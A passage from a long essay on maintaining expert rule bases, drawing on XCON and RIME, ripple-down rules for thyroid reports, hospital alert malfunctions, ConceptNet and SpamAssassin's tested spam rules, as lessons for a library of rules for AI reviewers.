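Keeping the rules correct was harder with several authors. McDermott wrote most of the first version himself, and even that contained needless duplication. Digital then put five people in charge of the rules, and their programming experience ranged from almost none to a great deal. The language they used imposed no organisation on the rules. One person could make XCON choose between two cabinets by recording a special fact, while another could rely on the engine selecting more specific rules first. Both methods might work, but the next maintainer had to recognise which one had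 been used before they could safely change the rules.

### RIME

Digital responded by developing a new rule-based language, RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit"), and began rewriting XCON in it. *The Taming of R1*, a 1986 article by RIME's designers, describes the method, which divides the work into problem spaces, each for one kind of decision. Within a problem space, developers write separate rules to propose possible actions, rule out unsuitable ones, choose among the rest, and carry out the choice. This makes the role of each rule visible and gives developers a common way to write rules for similar decisions.

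In the invented example, the adaptor rule and the tall-cabinet rule would each propose an action. A maintainer could look through the rules for choosing between proposals and see that none covered this pair. RIME should make that gap easier to find than when the choice depends on which fact is newest, though it would not supply the missing rule.

While Digital was still writing the new version, Soloway and colleagues, one of whom helped to design RIME, assessed whether it would be easier to maintain than the old one. They therefore could not compare the repairs each version needed over several years. Their paper is good evidence that Digital considered the old structure too costly to keep, but it cannot show how much work RIME eventually saved.

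### What Digital paid for

In early 1980 McDermott was still correcting XCON's rules on monthly visits to Digital, much as one person had maintained MYCIN's. Digital then set up a group of 12: a manager, five people to maintain and extend the rules, three to collect component data, and three to fit the program into the factories' work. The five rule maintainers each took about three months to become proficient in the language the rules were written in. According to Polit, the group as a whole needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could manage alone.

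Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. When Digital acquired XSEL, a related program that helped sales staff put orders together, XCON's maintainers had no time to maintain it too. The company started a training programme, with 14 weeks of classes followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, partly to make sure it had enough people to support such systems.

Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, states that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and that it saved about $25 million a year. A University of Auckland course text reports that Digital claimed savings of around $40 million a year, and puts the cost of the system at "many millions". Neither source gives a calculation, and the gap between the two figures is a reason not to rely on either. Still, a team of 100 people at $100,000 each would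 have cost $10 million a year, so Digital would have had good reason to keep paying for a team of that size even if the true savings were only half the smaller figure.

XCON has been cited both as a warning that rule bases decay and as proof that they can succeed. Its structure did decay. The rules became harder to change even with trained staff and steady funding, and Digital had to rewrite the system after McDermott had already rewritten it once. But the fact that half of the rules changed each year is not in itself a sign of decay, since it mostly means that the products were changing and someone was keeping the rules up to date. If the rules had become less correct, the configurations would have got worse, and Soloway and colleagues still found the performance satisfactory.

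So the evidence favours the more hopeful reading, though only for an owner with Digital's resources and motives. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* reviewed a decade of work in 1989, when Digital's staff were still developing the system. Few other rule bases got that far. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) described its own system as one of "a very few" that had ever entered operation. XCON is a famous survivor, so its record cannot show how often paid maintenance is enough.

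Digital also had an unusually direct way of finding XCON's mistakes. Factory staff who thought it had configured a system wrongly filled in a form, an engineer worked out the cause, and the group assigned somebody to fix it. Digital paid for these fixes, and it also bore the cost when a machine could not be assembled. By contrast, someone who contributes a rule to a public library for AI reviewers has usually made no promise to maintain it, and may never hear from the people whose reviews it makes worse.

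## Garvan thyroid reports: adding rules as exceptions

XCON's users reported its mistakes for someone else to fix. Researchers in Sydney developed a way for the person who notices a mistake to correct the rules in a minute or two, without a programmer. They did this because they'd had trouble with their own expert system, GARVAN-ES1, which wrote comments on thyroid blood tests at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research to help general practitioners interpret the results.

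GARVAN-ES1 went into routine use in 1984, and its developers maintained it until at least 1989 (Richards, 2009, *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*). It produced about 6,000 interpretations a year from some 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses (Gaines and Compton, *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*). Paul Compton helped build the system and later worked at the University of New South Wales.

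The thyroid gland makes the hormones T4 (thyroxine) and T3. Another hormone, TSH, stimulates the gland and normally rises when the gland is failing. Low thyroid hormones with a high TSH therefore suggest primary hypothyroidism, a fault in the gland itself. But a serious illness elsewhere can also lower the thyroid hormones while the gland is healthy. Doctors call this the sick euthyroid state.

### How the rules grew

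*Thyroid Hormone Rules* (1989), the rule file for GARVAN-ES1, shows the effects of years of corrections. One rule searches the doctor's notes for words such as "hypothyroid". That search would also match "not hypothyroid", so the rule has a condition to exclude that phrase. Another rule looks for patients taking thyroxine, and its search words include the misspellings "throxin" and "thryoxin".

Other rules are much harder to follow. Rule 22310 suggests an overactive thyroid. The file keeps no earlier version of it, so the first block below is only the basic medical idea. The second puts the 1989 rule into plain words:

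```
Basic idea
IF    thyroid hormone is high
AND   TSH is low
AND   the patient is not taking thyroxine
THEN  suggest an overactive thyroid

Rule 22310 in 1989
IF    EITHER  T3 is missing or slightly low, TSH is missing,
              thyroid hormone is clearly high, and none of
              seven drugs, conditions or treatments applies
      OR      any one of three other patterns of results holds,
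              and the patient has no tumour, no thyroid surgery,
              and no known or suspected use of thyroxine
AND   T4 and T4U are not both low
THEN  suggest an overactive thyroid
```

The rule contains 30 tests when written out in full. The last line looks like a later addition. T4U is related to the proteins that carry thyroxine in the blood, and in other rules in the file, a low T4 with a low T4U indicates a shortage of those proteins. Someone probably saw the rule wrongly applied to such a patient and added a condition to prevent it.

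The file also has a rule that appears twice, and five rules marked "possibly wrong see ken". One condition can never be true because it requires the same test result to be both missing and normal. A neighbouring rule covers the patients that condition was probably meant for, so the mistake would not have shown up as a wrong report.

### Reasons that only work in context

Compton and Jansen argued in 1990 that these problems came from a mistaken idea of what experts provide. In their view, experts justify their decisions but never report how they reached them. Each justification is tailored to the situation in which the expert has to give it. It is accurate there but can fail when a programmer turns it into a rule for other situations.

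Suppose a trainee asks an expert why a patient with low thyroid hormones has primary hypothyroidism and not the sick euthyroid state. "Because the TSH is high" is a good answer, but it would be wrong as a general rule. GARVAN-ES1 had other explanations for a high TSH, including too low a dose of thyroxine and the effects of drugs for an overactive thyroid. The expert doesn't mention them because neither person is considering them.

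This goes further than Clancey's finding that MYCIN's physicians often couldn't explain their rules. If Compton and Jansen are right, a longer interview won't produce a complete rule, because the expert can't list in advance every situation the rule has to exclude. They based the argument on the maintenance of one system, which is weak evidence for a claim about experts in general. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* later called for an experiment on whether methods built on this view, including Compton's, were effective. The method could still be useful even if the psychology is only partly right.

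### Ripple-down rules

In Compton and Jansen's method, ripple-down rules, an expert adds each new rule to correct a particular mistake. The program starts with a default conclusion, such as "no thyroid disorder", and the expert reads its reports. When a report is wrong, the expert enters the right conclusion. The program then shows the new case beside the case stored with the rule that gave the wrong answer, and the expert must choose at least one feature that separates them. The chosen features become the condition of a new rule, which the program attaches as an exception to the old rule, leaving the old rule unchanged. The program stores the new case with the new rule as its "cornerstone case".

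Gaines and Compton illustrate this with cases from GARVAN-ES1. In the table, FTI is the free thyroxine index, an estimate of how much active thyroxine is in the blood. The program's label "ill" covers patients with another illness and anyone over 70.

| | Case 2 | Case 25 | Case 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3 and FTI | Low | Low | Low |
| TSH | Normal | High | Slightly high |
| Ill | Yes | No | Yes |
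| Woman of childbearing age | No | Yes | No |
| Right conclusion | Sick euthyroid state | Primary hypothyroidism | Possible hypothyroidism with another illness |

The default is wrong for case 2, so the expert adds a rule that low T3 and low FTI indicate the sick euthyroid state. Case 25 also has low T3 and FTI, so it gets the same conclusion, which is wrong this time. The expert compares it with case 2 and chooses the high TSH as the difference. Case 41 satisfies both rules and comes out as primary hypothyroidism. The expert compares it with case 25 and chooses the fact that the patient is ill. The rules now look like this:

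```
Default: no thyroid disorder
   Rule 2:  IF T3 is low AND FTI is low
            THEN sick euthyroid state
      Rule 25:  EXCEPT IF TSH is high
                THEN primary hypothyroidism
         Rule 41:  EXCEPT IF the patient is ill
                   THEN possible hypothyroidism with another illness
```

The program works down from the top, and the last rule whose conditions hold gives the conclusion. Rule 25 has only one written condition, the trainee's "because the TSH is high". A single condition is safe here because the program tests rule 25 only for patients who already satisfy rule 2, so the rule's position supplies the context that the expert left out.

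Rule 41 can change the conclusion only for patients who would otherwise have ended at rule 25. The expert had to choose a feature that case 25 lacks, so that case keeps its diagnosis. In the invented XCON example, by contrast, someone could add the rule for tall cabinets and displace the adaptor rule without ever seeing an adaptor. A prompt file doesn't limit the effect of a new rule either, because a model reads all the rules together and a new sentence may affect any of its judgements. A community could still store the case behind each rule and retest it.

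Comparing cases can also bring out knowledge that an interview might miss. If two patients have identical recorded features but different diagnoses, the expert has to either find a new feature to record or accept that the program can't tell them apart. Gaines and Compton report that an expert at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney introduced new concepts this way, including some that a learning program could not have derived from the existing data.

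Rebuilding GARVAN-ES1 with this method produced about 550 simpler rules, and the group went from writing about two rules a day to ten an hour. Part of that gain may have come from working through past cases in a field the group already knew well. The new rules had an error rate of 2.8% on 1,514 cases held back from the rebuilding.

### From PEIRS to commercial laboratories

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, which commented on many kinds of blood test at St Vincent's from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that a trainee pathologist built about 2,000 rules, all but 200 of them after the system went into use. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day and added comments to about 100, which a pathologist checked. PEIRS ended because the hospital installed a new information system that couldn't exchange cases with it, evidently not because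 the rules were too hard to keep correct.

Members of the group then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the method to laboratories. Its largest rule base has about 16,000 rules, and pathologists write the rules themselves after a few days' training. Adding a rule typically takes a minute or two, and Richards reports that the time does not rise even with thousands of rules already in place. In one rule base that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, the pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and ten hours or less in each later year. The total is about 98 hours at most, or two minutes a rule, which is far less work than XCON required. This total excludes the reading that uncovers mistakes, which the pathologists were already doing as part of their job.

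The error rate is much less certain. Compton (2013), in *Auto-Validation with RippleDown*, analysed 7.5 million reports from 12 laboratories in 2011. The laboratories released 85.4% of them without a human check. Staff changed 9.7% of the reports they checked, but only 3.5% of those changes, or about 0.3% of the checked reports, led to a new rule. Compton suggests that the 0.3% figure may be the best measure of real errors, because staff also changed reports for trivial reasons, such as preferring their own wording.

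The 0.3% probably understates the error rate. A mistake counts only if someone refers the case for a new rule and a senior expert agrees to write one, and laboratories differ in how often they do this. One laboratory that checked every report wrote rules for 53% of the reports it changed, or about 1.3% of all its reports. It handled complicated letters about bone density, so its true error rate may also have been higher. Nobody measured errors in the 85.4% of reports that went out unread.

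Direct checks can show worse performance, as Compton's survey of other systems shows. Specialists reviewed 591 blood reports that a rival program, Valab, had processed. Valab had released 29.3% of the reports that the specialists agreed a person should have looked at. A similar study of ripple-down rules would be better evidence of their accuracy than the laboratories' logs. Compton's paper is also a vendor's publication, and Compton owns a small share of Pacific Knowledge Systems.

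### Where the method falls short

The program checks only that the chosen feature separates two cases, not that it is the right medical reason. It would have let the expert separate case 41 from case 25 by the patient's age. Even a sensible feature can still make a rule too broad. Suppose a fourth patient is ill and has low T3 and FTI, but a clearly high TSH. The three rules above would conclude possible hypothyroidism with another illness. GARVAN-ES1's original rules gave that diagnosis only when the TSH was slightly high, so they would have concluded primary hypothyroidism.

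The order of the cases matters too. If case 41 had arrived before case 25, the expert would have compared it with case 2. Both patients were ill, so the expert could not have used illness to tell them apart, but could have used the slightly high TSH. Case 25 would then have needed its own exception to rule 2, for a high TSH. With those rules, the fourth patient would get the same diagnosis as in GARVAN-ES1. The same expert and the same three cases can therefore produce different advice for the next patient. Further corrections should reduce these differences if the right cases turn up and someone reads the reports.

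Exceptions also lead to repetition, because a fact that matters in several branches may need a separate rule in each, and correcting one branch doesn't automatically correct the others. When Gaines and Compton had a learning program derive ripple-down rules from the same 9,514 cases, it needed 174 rules, while the expert had written 550. The expert's rules were shorter, so the difference in total conditions was smaller, with 478 for the program and 731 for the expert. Later versions of the method can give several conclusions for one case, but two branches may then produce the same mistake, so commercial versions copy the correction to both.

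Most importantly, the method needs an expert who notices the errors. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* concedes that even apparently complete systems are liable to make "stupid errors", and that experts tend to speculate when asked about patterns they have never seen. It therefore makes sense to wait for real cases, but each gap in the rules then remains until a patient's case is handled wrongly and somebody notices. Richards describes an attempt to warn the expert. The program recorded the values it had seen with each conclusion and flagged any case outside them. It needed extra rules to suppress pointless warnings, such as those about whether a male patient was ovulating.

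The commercial software keeps people involved in other ways. Pacific Knowledge Systems' *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Ver 8.1* (2019) states that an expert must approve the first report of each kind before release. According to Compton, experts then decide what percentage of later reports of that kind can go out unread, and the program randomly chooses which ones to hold back for a person to check. In one laboratory, staff eventually stopped changing any of the reports they checked, although nobody had added more rules. Compton thinks the staff had decided their small changes weren't worth making. They might also have been reading less carefully, and nobody could tell from the logs which explanation was right.

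An expert has to keep reading because the right answers change. Gaines and Compton divided 43,472 thyroid cases from late 1979 to early 1990 into eight consecutive blocks and had the learning program derive rules from each. The rules from the first block got 0.5% of that block wrong, 4.3% of the second and 12.3% of the last. The sharpest change came in 1984, when the hospital altered its procedures. Because a program wrote these rules, the figures show how much the cases had changed, not how quickly an expert's rules would become inaccurate. Stored cases can't protect against this kind of change because they preserve the answer that was right when the expert stored them. An expert has to notice when that answer is no longer right.

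## Hospital alert rules: failures nobody noticed

Hospitals have run if-then rules on patient records for decades, the longest live test of rules written by experts. When a rule fires, the record software shows the clinician a message, for example that two drugs interact or that a patient is due for a test. These alerts are harder to check than the thyroid reports, because a rule that stops working produces no message to check.

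### What an alert depends on

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid. In plain words, the rule was:

```
WHEN  a clinician opens the patient's record
IF    the patient has taken amiodarone for at least a year
AND   the record has no TSH test from the past year
THEN  suggest ordering a TSH test
```

The software identified amiodarone by an internal code, 40. In many hospitals the pharmacy controls the drug codes and the laboratory controls the test codes. An alert also relies on the record software, and sometimes on an outside service that tracks which drugs belong to which class. People who change any of these can break a rule without opening it, and they may not know it exists.

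In November 2009 the hospital's code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert rule. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) reconstructed the failure in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so the alert still appeared for them. It could not appear for patients who started the drug later, but they were not due for a test in their first year, so the fault had no visible effect for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones.

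In February 2013 Adam Wright happened to use this alert in a demonstration of the software, and it failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed it the next day. To estimate how many alerts had been missed, the team fitted a trend to the periods when the alert had worked, allowing for quieter weekends. By that estimate, the alert should have fired about 33,300 times while the fault lasted, but it fired about 23,500 times.

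The team then drew graphs for all 201 active alerts. One that reminded clinicians to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011. Somebody had added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident, one about the child's sex and one about smoking. Neither condition had a value to match, so the software treated both as false and the rule could never fire. The fault lasted 850 days and suppressed about 177,000 alerts, although one child could account for several of them.

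Somebody later removed the two conditions, also without recording it. The manual log showed no change to the rule since 2006, and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to see what the rule had contained. They suspect that an engineer meant to edit a different rule. If so, any testing would have covered that rule, and the hospital had no regression cases to show that the lead rule had broken.

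Users noticed much sooner when a fault produced too many alerts. After one software upgrade, the hospital's alerts fired about 1.24 million times over a few days, when the team would have expected 381,000. Alerts suggested a mammogram and a Pap smear for a healthy two-month-old boy. Users complained at once. In 2012, an outside service began reporting that no drug was an antiplatelet, the class that includes aspirin, so an alert recommended these drugs for heart patients who were already taking them. Users again complained almost immediately, but the hospital still needed several weeks to find the cause.

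### How common the failures are

Wright and his colleagues also surveyed physicians in charge of information systems at American health care organisations, and 29 replied. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 reported four or more a year. Eighteen blamed upgrades to the record software, and 18 blamed changes to codes or data fields. Users had reported malfunctions to 24 respondents, while only nine had found any through ongoing tests. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence.

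The respondents were volunteers from a professional mailing list, and people who had experienced trouble may have been more willing to answer. The survey therefore can't give a national rate. It could also miss failures, since respondents could report only the silent alerts that someone had discovered.

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) gives a better idea of the causes because it classifies a larger collection of cases. It covers 68 cases from 14 American sites, gathered from interviews, a survey and hospital data.

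| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Staff built a sound design incorrectly | 14 | An alert for an inhaled drug also fired for the nasal spray |
| The design itself was wrong | 11 | An expert listed only one of two kinds of heparin, a blood thinner |
| A new code or term appeared | 10 | A rule did not include a new form of an epilepsy drug |
| The record software had a defect | 10 | Importing a rule scrambled its diagnosis codes |
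| Staff moved rules between systems | 7 | An unfinished rule went live by accident |
| Values or units changed | 6 | Stored weights changed from pounds to kilograms |
| Other causes | 10 | A flu reminder stayed off because the person who switched it on each year was on leave |

More than half of the rules, 37 of the 68, had been wrong since the day they went live, so a lack of upkeep after launch explains only some of the failures. The heparin case is closer to a failure to elicit what the expert knew, because the expert's list left out something any specialist would know.

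In 33 cases the alert appeared when it shouldn't have, and in 18 it failed to appear when it should. The collection probably includes too few missing alerts, because users reported 37 of the malfunctions and they notice a wrong alert much more readily than a missing one. False alarms may therefore not be the more common fault.

### Why hospitals could not simply share rules

Many hospitals need the same alerts, and writing each one separately is wasteful. The Arden Syntax, named after the New York estate where its designers met in 1989, is a standard format for exchanging them. According to *A national clinical decision support infrastructure*, the main international standards body for health software adopted it, and several commercial record systems support it. Each rule is a separate module. *Knowledge-Based Query Construction Using the CDSS Knowledge Base for Efficient Evidence Retrieval*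 lists what a module contains, including its author, its purpose, its supporting citations and the rule itself. Here is a simplified, invented version of the rule for amiodarone:

```
data:    start    := read first {medication, code 40};
         last_tsh := read last {lab result, code TSH};
evoke:   a clinician opens the record
logic:   if start is more than 1 year ago
         and last_tsh is missing or more than 1 year old
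         then conclude true;
action:  write "Consider ordering a TSH test.";
```

The standard defines the language outside the curly braces but leaves the text inside them to each hospital, because every hospital's database has its own structure and codes. A second hospital could copy the medical logic but would have to rewrite and test both database queries. Specialists call this the curly braces problem.

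Filling in the braces can take more than looking up a code. If the second hospital records when a physician last renewed a prescription, but not when the patient first took the drug, the query will run but the rule will be wrong. The standard would not have prevented the failure in Boston either, because the code that changed is inside the braces.

Sharing rules could be difficult even within one organisation. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* describes 2,300 medication rules for outpatient records that would probably have been useful in other settings. Staff would have had to recreate them by hand, because the organisation's systems stored and ran rules in different ways and most rules used local dictionaries. A skill for an AI agent is usually much easier to copy because it describes the data in words, although the copies can then diverge.

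Hospitals now share many alerts by buying them from outside vendors. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 staff at the same Boston hospital, which had since moved to a commercial record system. Most of its current alerts came as a bundle from vendors, who had not ranked them by importance. Khan and Schnipper point out that vendors want a complete set so that nobody can blame them for an omission, while clinicians want as few false alarms as possible.

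### What overrides reveal

A clinician overrides an alert by dismissing it and continuing with the order. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. An override may be the right decision, so these rates don't prove alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts after seeing too many useless ones. One clinician in Boston described allergy warnings for drugs the patient had taken six times during the last hospital stay.

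In most of the studies, pharmacists or physicians went back to patients' records and judged whether each override was justified:

| Subject of the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged justified |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

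Each study set its own criteria, which explains some of the spread. A high override rate alone is weak evidence that clinicians are careless. Poly and colleagues include figures from intensive care units in 2016 and 2017, where prescribers overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts and reviewers judged 87.5% of those overrides justified. Prescribers in the same units overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, so they were evidently still distinguishing between some kinds of alert. They were less careful with dose alerts. They overrode 96.8% of these and had a good reason less than half the time.

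Some evidence suggests that people pay less attention to alerts as they see more of them. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014) covers warnings about drugs that depend on or can harm the kidneys. The 40 prescribers who triggered more than 20 of these warnings overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for everyone else. Reviewers found the 40 prescribers' overrides justified slightly less often than their colleagues', which would be surprising if the 40 overrode more warnings simply because the warnings were less useful for their patients. The reviewers checked only 289 overrides, so this evidence is only suggestive.

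When most alerts are wrong, people can end up dismissing the useful ones too, as prescribers did with the Boston hospital's kidney alerts. EHRIntelligence, a trade publication, reports that in 2017 and 2018 prescribers there overrode all 37,100 alerts that recommended a change of dose. Reviewers considered 90.5% of the overrides justified, but they also considered 12.5% of the alerts appropriate. False positives from AI reviewers create the same risk that kernel developers will dismiss correct comments on their patches.

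Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for injuries from drugs, and all five found more of them after unjustified overrides. The studies were observational, so they can't establish that obeying the alerts would have prevented the injuries. But they give hospitals a reason to remove useless alerts and keep useful ones, which a target for the override rate alone would not achieve.

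### Monitoring, review and retirement

Hospitals can detect many silent failures by counting how often each alert fires. In one case from the taxonomy, a fault cut off an outside service that advised on X-rays and other scans. No alerts appeared for four days and nobody complained. An automatic monitor caught the fault because the count had dropped from more than 1,000 a day to zero. Firing data uncovered 17 of the 68 malfunctions in the taxonomy, more than any other method except reports from users.

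Counting alerts works less well for a slow decline, like that of the amiodarone alert, or for a rule that was wrong from the start, which never had a normal rate to compare with. The Boston hospital now runs new alerts in "silent mode" for a few weeks, recording when they would fire without showing them to anyone. This gives staff a chance to correct a bad rule before it interrupts a clinician.

Someone still has to explain a change in the count. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 pop-up alerts from the first half of 2023 at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. The count for one alert, which warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection, rose sharply in April 2023.

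A panel of more than 30 experts didn't recognise this alert. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Interviews revealed that the rise came around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. The alert's designers had intended it for infection control staff, but it now interrupted bedside nurses, who thought the matter was outside their job. As with the changing thyroid cases, regression cases would not have revealed the problem. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing the alert only to infection control staff, and concluded that each alert needs a continuing owner among the people whose work it affects.

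Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee asked clinicians to review its alerts, and ran the programme partly as a game. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme's ten steps, which include reading the comments of people who overrode an alert, checking the medical evidence, and asking whether the alert should exist at all. Over two three-month rounds, participants reviewed 84 of the centre's 419 alerts. The 419 alerts had been firing about 488,000 times a week in total, and that number fell by 15.4%. The reduction is useful, but the study compared firing rates before and after the programme without a control group, and fewer alerts do not necessarily mean better care.

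Such programmes are hard to copy. *A Discount Approach to Reducing Nursing Alert Burden* (2024) notes that they often rely on standing committees and many hours of analysts' time. Each alert may not cost much to maintain. Khan and Schnipper cite an estimate of $252 to $518 to create a drug alert, plus 10–20% of that each year for maintenance, which comes to about $100 a year at most. The larger difficulty in Boston was getting people to make time for reviews and agree to changes.

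The Boston information systems team meets every month to consider alerts that clinicians rarely accept, usually 1% of the time or less. It then has to consult the committees that approved them, which are often reluctant to retire them. The hospital retires at most two of its thousands of alerts a month, so removing even 1,000 would take more than 40 years. Its administrators count an alert as successful if it works as designed and gives accurate information, whether or not it changes what clinicians do. Khan and Schnipper interviewed few people at a single hospital, and those who agreed to talk may have had unusually strong opinions. But the slow pace of retirement does not depend on their opinions, and a member of the team admitted that staff had "probably slacked a bit" on reviewing alerts after launch.

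## Rules written by volunteers: Open Mind Common Sense, SpamAssassin and EasyList

Digital and the hospitals paid people to write their rules and keep them correct. A public library of rules for AI reviewers depends mostly on contributors who are free to leave, so volunteer projects are a closer precedent. Open Mind Common Sense accepted almost anything the public typed. SpamAssassin tests contributed rules on real email before releasing them, and EasyList, an ad-blocking list, relies on the judgement of a few editors.

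### A million sentences from the public

The Open Mind Common Sense project at the MIT Media Lab began collecting everyday knowledge over the internet in 2000. Its purpose was similar to Cyc's, but its contributors wrote ordinary English and needed no training. The aim was to collect facts so obvious that people rarely write them down. In *ConceptNet 3*, Havasi, Speer and Alonso give the example of someone who mentions buying groceries and doesn't add that they paid with money.

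Visitors to the website answered questions such as "What is one reason that you would ride a bicycle?" or filled in the blanks in a sentence like "___ can be used to ___". A program then compared each sentence with a list of patterns. For example, it could use "a pen can be used to write" to link "pen" to "write" with the label UsedFor. These links formed a network called ConceptNet. The first version had 1.6 million links, generated from 700,000 sentences that more than 14,000 people had contributed (Liu and Singh 2004, *ConceptNet*). Havasi, one of the project's founders, recalls in *Open Mind Common Sense* that the English collection eventually passed a million sentences from over 35,000 contributors.

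In 2002, judges rated three quarters of a random sample of the statements "largely true", and 84% common enough for people to know by high school. This is a respectable result for untrained volunteers, but at that rate 700,000 statements would include about 175,000 that were not largely true.

The third version of ConceptNet, in 2007, used a score to try to separate good statements from bad ones. A statement started with one point for the person who had entered it and gained another each time someone else independently entered the same thing. Visitors could also raise or lower the score by a point. "Dogs are a kind of animal" reached 101. The program classed a statement as unreliable only if its score was zero or less, so "A garage is for asdfghjkl" counted as reliable until somebody noticed it and voted it down.

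Most of the points came from repetition, which is a reasonable way to identify common sense because a fact that many people volunteer is probably one that most people know. Repetition would work poorly for judging an AI reviewer's rules. The most useful rule about a kernel lock may come from the only person who understands that lock, while dozens of people could independently suggest checking for spelling mistakes.

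The website also used its existing statements to prompt visitors for new ones. If two things appeared in many of the same kinds of statement, the program took another statement about one and asked a visitor whether it was also true of the other. TEIRESIAS had used a similar method to suggest a missing condition to MYCIN's experts. Both methods help contributors fill gaps, but neither checks whether the existing entries are correct.

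Removing bad entries took much longer. According to the release notes for ConceptNet 5.5.5 (2017), the developers filtered out harmful statements from "disruptive or confused" contributors to Open Mind. They had filtered some of these before, but the filters stopped working when ConceptNet changed how it stored words. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2017) describes what was probably the change responsible. Earlier versions had cut English words down to a base form, so that "United States" became "unite state", but the new version kept words as people wrote them. A filter that looked for the old form would find nothing and give no error, much like the amiodarone alert after the drug's code changed.

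By then Open Mind supplied only a small part of the network. Of ConceptNet's 21 million links, 18.1 million came from Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary. This brought in a different kind of error, because ConceptNet kept the link between a slur and its meaning but dropped any label marking the slur as offensive. Someone who looked up an ordinary word could therefore get a list of hateful synonyms. For version 5.8, in 2020, lead developer Robyn Speer made the program read Wiktionary's warning labels and added to a handmade list of links to exclude. Speer checked many of the results but, according to the release notes, could not check them all and could check only in English.

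In April 2021 Speer left Luminoso, the company that had supported the work, and could no longer update the project's site (Speer 2021, *ConceptNet blog*). In the final post, Speer gave a new address and promised that ConceptNet would continue. The old home page, ConceptNet's *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, advises people who want to add a word to edit Wiktionary. Tens of thousands of people had written Open Mind's sentences, and a decade later cleaning them was largely one person's job. The sentences are still in the data, but the project no longer collects new ones.

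The collection was still useful. ConceptNet helped several language programs do better on tests of reasoning, although the top three systems in a 2019 contest used no outside knowledge of this kind. Speer described the network to other researchers as "noisy" and advised them to treat it as a starting point (Speer 2020, *ConceptNet in Context*). A program that draws on millions of loose associations can tolerate many bad ones, but a patch's author has to deal with each false report, so a library for AI reviewers needs stricter selection.

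### Testing rules on sorted mail

SpamAssassin, a free program that filters junk email, has a stricter method. Each rule checks a message for one feature. Signs of spam, such as a suspicious phrase or a forged-looking header, add points to the message's score, and signs of legitimate mail subtract points. By default, the program treats a message as spam once its score reaches 5.0, which usually takes several matching rules.

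Anyone can propose a SpamAssassin rule. Volunteers test proposed rules on their own email, which they have sorted by hand into spam and legitimate messages, and send the project a log of which rules matched which messages. The messages stay on the volunteers' computers, so volunteers don't have to donate their private mail, which few people would do.

Suppose two proposed rules each match 4% of the spam, but the first matches 0.01% of the legitimate mail and the second matches 3%. A message that matches the first rule is far more likely to be spam than one that matches the second, so the project would keep the first and drop the second. The decision doesn't depend on the contributors' reputations or the wording of the rules. Volunteers can repeat the test as new mail arrives, which also reveals rules that no longer catch any spam.

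The project then sets the scores for all the rules together. For version 3.2.0 it used a genetic algorithm, a search method that starts with many possible sets of scores, keeps the ones that sort the logged messages best, and combines and alters them to make the next batch. A good set gives a total of at least 5.0 to most spam and to very little legitimate mail. If two rules nearly always match the same messages, the search can divide the points between them, an adjustment that MYCIN's physicians had to make by hand.

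All this is possible because correctly labelled mail is easy to get. Most people can recognise spam in a second or two, and they have to sort their mail anyway. To select rules for AI reviewers in the same way, a community would need a large set of patches or papers whose faults it already knew. Software projects could build one from old bugs and the patches that caused them. A set of papers would be harder to build, since specialists may need days to decide whether an analysis is wrong, and they may not agree.

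### The rule that expired

On 1 January 2010, one of SpamAssassin's tested rules began to penalise ordinary mail. The rule, FH_DATE_PAST_20XX, was supposed to catch messages dated far in the future, a trick that can keep spam at the top of an inbox. It searched the date for "20" followed by a digit from 1 to 9 and then any digit, so it matched every year from 2010 to 2099.

SpamAssassin keeps up to four scores for a rule, depending on whether an installation uses network checks and whether it uses a filter that learns from the user's mail. Romero (2010), in *Y2K10 spamassassin bug, 2010 year mails discared as spam*, lists this rule's scores as 2.075, 3.384, 3.554 and 3.188. These are high for a single rule, but they suited the mail used in the search. Version 3.2.0 came out in 2007, and in the mail that volunteers had then, almost any message dated 2010 or later would have been spam. The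 collections could not include ordinary mail from 2010, so the rule would also have passed a more careful test on the same messages.

Suppose a shop sends the same newsletter on 31 December 2009 and again on 1 January 2010. The scores in this example are invented, except for the 3.2 points for the date. Grepular's *SpamAssassin 2010 Bug* (2010) reports that the rule added those points to a legitimate email.

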